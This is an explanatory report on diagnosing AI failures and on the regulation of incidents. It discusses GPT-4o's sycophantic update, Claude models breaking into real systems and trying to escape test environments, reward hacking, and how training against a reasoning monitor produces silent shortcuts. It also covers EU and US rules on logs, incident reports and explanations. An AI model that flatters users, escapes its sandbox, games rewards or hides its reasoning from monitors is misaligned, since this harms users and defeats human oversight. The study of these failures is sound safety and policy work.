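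Engineers can test their review process on old failures too. Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the changes that had introduced the bug in Claude Code's handling of old reasoning. Given enough of the surrounding code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. A test on one known bug doesn't measure how many others the reviewer would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

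The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might make the assistant less capable, the company also releases it gradually, with a "soak period" in which engineers watch the change before releasing it more widely.

### Rollback and repair

Rolling back a system restores an earlier version, while repairing it changes the faulty part. A rollback can come before any diagnosis if the trouble began with a recent release, the old version was acceptable and staff can restore it quickly. In that case, waiting for an explanation would expose more people to the fault. If the rollback works, it also narrows the search for the cause to whatever the release changed. A rollback won't help if the cause is outside the release, such as a courier strike.

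A retailer that only rolls back a faulty release loses the release's improvements, and the next release may have the same fault. A rollback can also destroy evidence, so engineers should save the failing version and its traces first. Workarounds can also hide faults. The one Anthropic added for disappearing tokens in December 2024 hid a second fault until engineers removed the workaround in August 2025.

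Developers can combine the two methods during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in February, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic restored a copy of the model from before it learned these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the training tasks before continuing. Without those changes, the model would probably have learned the habits again.

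### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. A small A/B test measured users' ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the product, and it suggested that people liked the new version.

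Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but it hadn't explicitly asked these testers to look for it, and none of its release tests tracked it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of some testers' impressions, even though the measurements were favourable. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test had measured whether people liked the replies, and flattery can make people like a reply more. A larger test with the same metrics might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

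The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These ratings had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory seemed to make the problem worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

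This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI described no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The rollback couldn't separate them because it removed all the changes at once. Testing every combination of just three changes would require eight versions of the model.

OpenAI also changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned a trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

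These changes make sense whatever caused the sycophancy, because the release tests hadn't checked for it. But they haven't prevented every side effect of a reward. The goblins in OpenAI's later models came partly from a reward meant to encourage a particular personality.

### Anthropic's changes after its 2026 incidents

When Anthropic learned that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, it paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended the riskier parts of training for several weeks. During the pause, its engineers built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

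Anthropic asked outside testers to follow new rules, several of which address causes it had found in its investigations. Testers should verify that the environment is isolated and that the task has a solution. They should state which systems are in scope, and write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if a misconfigured environment does have internet access. But an instruction may become less effective during a long run, as reminders to Mythos 5 did within a few turns, so the rules also include continuous monitoring.

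Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. This is a useful regression test, but the company built the monitors with those incidents in mind, so they may work less well on unfamiliar behaviour. Anthropic also tested an existing safeguard, Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The last figure may be low because auto mode is instructed to allow ordinary security exercises, which that run closely resembled.

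The company also added simulated versions of the incidents to its standard pre-release tests. In a security exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In other simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to leave its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

These figures are weak evidence that the changes made after the incidents worked. Anthropic hadn't closely tracked biased reasoning before its investigation, and it attributes the decline in that behaviour to training changes it had made independently. Mythos 5 also behaved unusually badly. In the same security exercise, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, less often than either newer model.

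There is better evidence that flawed training tasks can cause such behaviour. In April 2026, before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or rewarding cheating, and used them again only after they were repaired. Some flawed tasks had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

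Anthropic later trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. It then tested that version in a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models tested did, including Mythos 5, despite its conduct on the real internet. The contrast supports the decision to repair such tasks, but doesn't establish that they caused the real incidents.

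### How training spoils a measurement

If developers train a model until a detector stops finding a fault, they may only hide the fault, because training rewards any change that improves the measurement.

Suppose a model earns an average of 0.5 points for honest attempts at coding tasks and 1 point for a shortcut that fools the tests. Its developers subtract 0.8 points whenever a monitor reading its reasoning detects a shortcut. The monitor detects 90% of the shortcuts that the model describes and 10% of those it doesn't mention. The average scores are:

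- Honest attempt: 0.5
- Shortcut described in the reasoning: 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28
- Shortcut not mentioned: 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92

Training therefore favours taking the shortcut silently. A penalty of more than 5 points would make honest attempts score higher, but only if the monitor kept detecting 10% of silent shortcuts.

Google observed this effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, so a monitor that relied on such discussion would have recorded a large improvement. But features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them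 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in mentions in the first run.

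Developers sometimes train on written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed about 8% of the model's written reasoning to the reward. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier, smaller error also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier error. Anthropic says it added safeguards against such leaks when it overhauled its training software in April.

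Exempting a model's reasoning from penalties may not be enough to keep that reasoning open. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments on tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Researchers penalised the model for mentioning the cheating in its final output, and found that this can also make its reasoning less open, even though the judge never sees the reasoning.

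### Keeping some signals out of training

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the signals they use to detect misbehaviour. Training on those signals teaches the model to evade them, so developers can't detect misbehaviour when they most need to. Google DeepMind is looking for exceptions, and its *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* mentions a framework for deciding when developers can train on a model's written reasoning without seriously weakening their ability to monitor it.

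Holding a signal back can make fixes much slower. A developer who reads a model's plan to cheat can't simply penalise the plan, and must instead find and repair whatever rewarded cheating. Some misbehaviour may continue in the meantime.

Developers can also make a metric misleading by using it to choose between versions. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 10% of cases, and tests each version on 200 cases. The best-scoring version will appear to misbehave in only about 6% of them by chance alone. The company would need new cases to measure the chosen version fairly.

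The retailer faces the same problem when it improves its prompts. If engineers keep rewriting them until an AI judge passes the replies, the replies may score well without helping customers. To guard against this, the retailer can set aside 400 human-labelled requests each month that engineers don't use to write or choose prompts. In a month like June, about 68 of those requests would be failures, which engineers couldn't study until a new sample had replaced the old one.

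## Evidence for regulators: results and causes

Few laws written for AI apply to the retailer's refund assistant. But suppose the retailer starts selling shoes on credit in Europe and the United States, and uses a model to decide which customers may borrow. European Union law treats that use as high-risk, and US law entitles a customer who is refused credit to the reasons for the refusal.

Some rules of this kind require measured results, such as a model's accuracy in use, and others require an account of what caused an incident. A person harmed by a decision may also have a right to the reasons for it. Some rules require only records, for use in any later investigation. The retailer could show that its credit model predicts defaults very well and still be unable to tell a customer why it refused her credit.

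The main rules are the EU's AI Act, a voluntary EU code for general-purpose models, three sets of US federal rules, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

| Rule | Evidence required | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Records: automatic logs | Throughout the system's life | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Results: stated accuracy and how the provider measured it | Before sale, then throughout use | Same dates |
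| AI Act, Article 72 | Results: monitoring after sale | Continuous | Formally applies, but practical effect unclear |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Causes: incident report and investigation | 2, 10 or 15 days to report | Formally applies, but practical effect unclear |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for a decision | None stated | Formally applies, but practical effect unclear |
| EU code of practice | Causes: incident report with root cause analysis | 2 to 15 days for a first report | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
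| US bank guidance | Results, and a review of the model's design | None | Reissued April 2026, not enforceable |
| US credit law | Reasons for a refusal | 30 days | In force |
| US medical device law | Results: tests for planned changes | Before release of each change | In force |
| California SB 53 | Records: incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | In force since January 2026 |
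| New York RAISE Act | Records: incident report | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit | Every year from 2028 | Applies from the start of 2027 |

### The EU's dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. These are AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I), or AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

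The postponement covers only the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems, set technical requirements and list companies' duties. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 didn't change, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The duties to monitor systems, report incidents and explain decisions are in a different chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the date for incident reports. But these duties concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply yet. Probably nobody can breach the duties before December 2027, though the amending regulation doesn't settle this.

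Older systems have a further exemption. If the retailer's credit model enters service before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An awkward side effect is that redesigning a faulty old system may bring it under the full set of rules, while leaving the fault alone doesn't. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a change in design.

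### Logs, accuracy and monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result.

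An investigator could use those entries to reconstruct what happened but not to rerun the match, because the minimum doesn't include the software version. The retailer would need to log the version of its credit model, the applicant's data, the score and the pass mark. Other articles set a minimum of six months for keeping logs. That may be long enough to investigate a complaint, but a borrower can take years to default, so a retailer that deletes its logs after six months won't be able to connect many decisions with their outcomes.

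Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance over the system's life, but the Act sets no minimum figure. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metrics they used in the instructions. The developers of the 1990s pneumonia network could have reported its AUC there without revealing what the network had learned about asthma.

Monitoring after sale should expose problems that the stated figure doesn't. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* describes it as collecting and reviewing experience from systems in use. Providers must base it on a written plan. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies can therefore tailor the plan to their system, but two lenders may give a regulator figures that measure different things.

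### Reporting and investigating serious incidents

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report can be incomplete.

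The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. Replaying the incident on a preserved copy wouldn't alter the system. An emergency rollback is harder to classify, since its purpose is to contain harm. But a provider that saves the failing version first can roll back without losing the evidence.

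A reasonable likelihood of a link is a much lower standard than a diagnosis, and the deadlines make the lower standard necessary. If a law required a final cause within 15 days, many of the reported causes would be wrong. Anthropic needed weeks to find its three server bugs in 2025. In 2026 it published an explanation of why Claude had attacked real systems, then withdrew it about two months later.

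It is still unsettled how strong a causal link has to be. The European Commission published draft guidance in late September 2025, after the Act's deadline for guidance had passed (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the guidance covers how to assess causality, and still lists it as a draft on a page that takes account of the 2026 amendments.

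The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Since August 2025 the Act has required their providers to track and report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to do so. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the code, providers submit an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident ends. This timetable suits investigations better than a single deadline.

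The code is also more explicit about causes than Article 73. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what a report contains, including the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

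A list of contributing factors may not identify a root cause. For the £240 refund, a company could report the wrong amount, the customer's request and the failed check without mentioning the misleading field in the order database. The report would be accurate, but a regulator couldn't tell from it what to change. The listed contents also don't include any account of the computation inside the model.

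### Reasons for a single decision

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and that they consider has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The company that used the system has to explain, even if another company built it. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it.

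AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that that last condition may limit Article 86's practical effect, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an equivalent right. The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions that software makes alone, so Article 86 should matter most when a member of staff makes the decision after seeing the software's score.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. If a customer learns only that "the credit score was the main element", she can't tell whether the model counted a debt she repaid last year, so she doesn't know to correct the record.

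In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set a useful standard under the GDPR for explaining automated decisions. In a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that it may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, but that providing a complex formula is not enough. This standard is close to the interventionist account of explanation. Anyone with access to the model can check such an explanation by changing the data and rerunning the model.

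In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the pass mark.

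The regulation's official commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the retailer's pass mark is 80:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
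| Existing debts | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 65 | 80 | 90 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is on debts (10 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, and on credit history (15 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Both comparisons describe the scoring system accurately, but neither is designed to find what would have changed the decision. For example, raising her debt score to 30 would bring her total to only 75, so the lender would still refuse her.

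These points add up, so the calculation is easy. In a neural network, the effect of a debt may depend on income, so the lender needs an attribution method. The ranking of reasons may depend on which method it picks. The commentary requires reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually considered. A language model's account of why it refused someone may not be faithful, so it is a poor basis for a notice.

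### Bank models and medical devices

US bank regulators have distinguished a model's results from its reasoning since 2011, when guidance known as SR 11-7 divided the work of checking a model into three activities. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced that text but kept the three activities. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Where theory is of little help, reviewers can use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models.

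The pneumonia network would have done well on outcomes analysis and, if the reviewers had some way to find the asthma pattern, badly on conceptual soundness. But reviewing a model's design is different from diagnosing a failure. For example, a soundly designed credit model can start refusing good customers because a data feed has broken.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Standing is easy to overlook. Some of OpenAI's testers noticed that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o felt wrong, but the company released it anyway.

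The guidance has little legal force. A bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that reads loan applications, for which each bank has to choose its own controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from another of the three agencies, said that a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow "in the near future". On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

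The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, normally requires a new review when a manufacturer changes a device significantly. This is a problem for AI devices because their models change often. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, the tests the new version must pass, and the likely benefits and risks.

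For example, the maker of a skin cancer detector could plan to retrain it on images from new cameras. The plan might require the new version to find at least 95% of cancers in a fixed set of images, without raising more false alarms than the old one. Under the plan, the maker can release the new version without another submission only if it passes. The decision depends on measured results, and nobody has to explain how the retrained model works. This approach relies on the test images continuing to resemble patients' images, which can be checked only by measurement in use. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in the real world, including which signs of decline should prompt a response.

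### Incident and audit duties in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 concern companies that develop the most capable models. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it need not give a cause. New York allows only 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026), so officials there will get an earlier warning, but it will probably contain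 less information.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but doesn't require them to hire any. An audit could reveal that a company's search for incidents had missed a set of transcripts, as Anthropic's first search did. It is less suited to finding out why a model misbehaved, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety procedures without explaining any of the model's actions.

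### When an incident count becomes a safety claim

People will use the numbers published in mandatory reports to rank companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (September 2026) argues that this is often a mistake, using evidence from self-driving cars.

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their mileage and "disengagements", when the automated system hands over control or a person takes it. A company that tests on quiet roads tends to report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre. The reports have also left out testing on private roads and outside the state. California has since changed what companies must report, which makes comparisons over time unreliable. The state describes the reports as records of individual companies, not as comparisons between them.

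The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes instead. Crashes are more directly relevant to safety, but the data don't include the miles each company drove. Several reports may describe the same crash, early details may be wrong, and some companies learn of more crashes than others because their cars send back more data.

Both sources alert officials to problems, as intended, but a company that reports fewer events does not necessarily have safer cars. Suppose company A reports 20 crashes over 2 million miles and company B reports 60 over 10 million. A has fewer crashes but a higher rate, 10 per million miles compared with B's 6. The comparison changes again if human drivers have 12 crashes per million miles on A's city streets and 5 on B's suburban roads. A's cars then crash less often than human drivers on the same roads, and B's crash more often.

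The paper's third case is a study in which employees of Waymo, a robotaxi company, compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. This is much better evidence because it includes the number of miles driven and a comparison with human drivers. It still depends on how well the human estimates match the roads and conditions Waymo's cars faced.

Even good data may be too scarce to measure the most serious outcomes. If deaths occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The rate for human drivers in the United States is roughly one death per 100 million miles. A car with that rate would have a 93% chance of driving 7.14 million miles without a death. The chance falls below 5% only after about 300 million miles.

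As a remedy, the paper proposes an "evaluation contract", written before anyone interprets the data. It states the claim, the outcome that represents it, the number of opportunities for that outcome, the conditions the claim covers, how the data were produced, and who had access to them. Evaluators would start with the decision they need to make and ask what evidence would support it, rather than start with whatever data they have.

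The retailer could use such a contract before citing its lower default rate as evidence that its credit model is better than a rival's. The retailer would have to state that neither lender knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This matters because a lender that accepts only the safest fifth of applicants will have few defaults even with a mediocre model.

The paper proposes the contract for deployed AI systems in general, but its only case study is self-driving cars, and it reports no trial of the contract. A contract also can't supply missing data. Still, the mistake the contract addresses could easily recur with AI incident reports. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and disclosed four incidents. A company that searched none would have had no incidents to disclose, so a simple count would rank it above Anthropic.

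### Could an explanation support a legal finding?

Federal judges in the United States decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1993, they have considered whether a method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it. These criteria overlap with the demand that an interpretation be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

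It would be hard to establish an error rate for most readings of a model's internal activity. Natural language autoencoders often produce false statements, so a court shouldn't conclude from their output alone that a model meant to deceive someone. A probe may have a known error rate, but its alarm doesn't establish a cause.

Regulators can rely much more on experiments on behaviour than on analyses of a model's activations. Suppose an expert runs 10,000 credit applications through the retailer's model twice, changing only the applicant's recorded sex. The decision changes in 300 cases, and in 280 of those the model refuses the version marked female. This is strong evidence that sex affected the decisions, and another expert could repeat the test without knowing anything about activations.

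A model that never receives the applicant's sex but infers it from her purchases is harder to test, because there is no single entry to change. Engineers could remove the part of the model's activations associated with sex and check whether refusals of women fall more than they do after random changes of the same size. If so, the model probably relied on something in that part of its activations. But that part might also carry information about income or part-time work, so the result would support a finding only together with other evidence.

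Regulators have good reasons to require causal accounts despite these difficulties. Some laws forbid making decisions for certain reasons rather than producing certain results, so a lender can break them even if its approval rates look normal. Some harms are too rare for any practical sample to measure their rate. Courts may also have to divide responsibility, and the usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened but for someone's act, which is a question about causes. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund because of a sentence in the prompt, the retailer is at fault, but if the supplier's training produced the refusal, the supplier may be.

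One argument for relying on outcomes is that regulators can specify them in advance and check them without trusting a company's explanation. Drug regulators have approved many drugs on this basis. Explanations give a company more room to choose. In experiments on tiny networks, several different explanations passed the same causal test, and a company facing a fine will prefer the one that blames its supplier. Requiring explanations may also reward whoever writes most persuasively. By contrast, a limit on wrongful loan refusals obliges the lender to fix the cause, whatever it is.

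Outcome tests seem the better basis for permitting routine use, where there are many cases and people discover the errors. They are least adequate after a rare and serious incident, when the outcome is already known and the authorities need to find out whether the incident will happen again. A legal duty to explain such an incident would be more useful if it required a prediction that an outsider could test, such as "the model stops when the prompt forbids the attack", rather than a description of the model's reasoning.

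The issue could arise soon under SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents to include a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The record proves that Claude Mythos Preview wrote a false line about its use of macros, but the evidence of deception is far weaker if "deceptive" also requires an intention to mislead. A regulator could avoid this problem by defining deception through behaviour alone, but the definition would then include some honest errors.

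### What outside investigators can examine

Testing a company's explanation requires access to the system. An investigator who can only send messages to a model can measure its replies but can't see whether a prompt, a tool or an old policy page produced them. Logs help separate those causes. Testing activations requires the trained network, and tracing a behaviour to its origin may require the training data.

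The company that holds the data needed for an evaluation usually has the greatest interest in the result. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes this tension between access and independence. Waymo's employees could produce a useful study because they had the company's mileage records, but their position inside the company is also why outsiders would like to check the study. Evaluation would often be impossible without companies' involvement, so the paper recommends openness about definitions and methods, controlled access to data, and replication by others where possible.

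Customers of AI companies have the same difficulty. The US bank guidance acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys. It recommends that the bank study the supplier's design as far as it can and analyse outcomes itself. The retailer could measure its rented model's mistakes this way, but couldn't inspect the activations behind them.

Regulators can compel companies to provide more evidence. The 2026 amendments put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises, order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and require them to retain data. It can also appoint independent experts and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average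 daily turnover on a company that obstructs it. A national authority, rather than the AI Office, would generally be responsible for the retailer's assistant, because different companies built the system and the model.

The power's wording leaves some doubt about how deep an inspection can go. Access to a system could mean a login, or the trained network and software for recording its activations. The code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific about outside evaluators. Its signatories agree to give some of them free access to the most capable version of a model, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

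An order to retain data also can't recover what a company has already deleted or never recorded. An investigator can recompute a model's activations, at least approximately, from the saved network and the exact text it processed, so companies don't need to store them all. But the company must have kept the version of the model that was running on the day, its prompts, and the results its tools returned.
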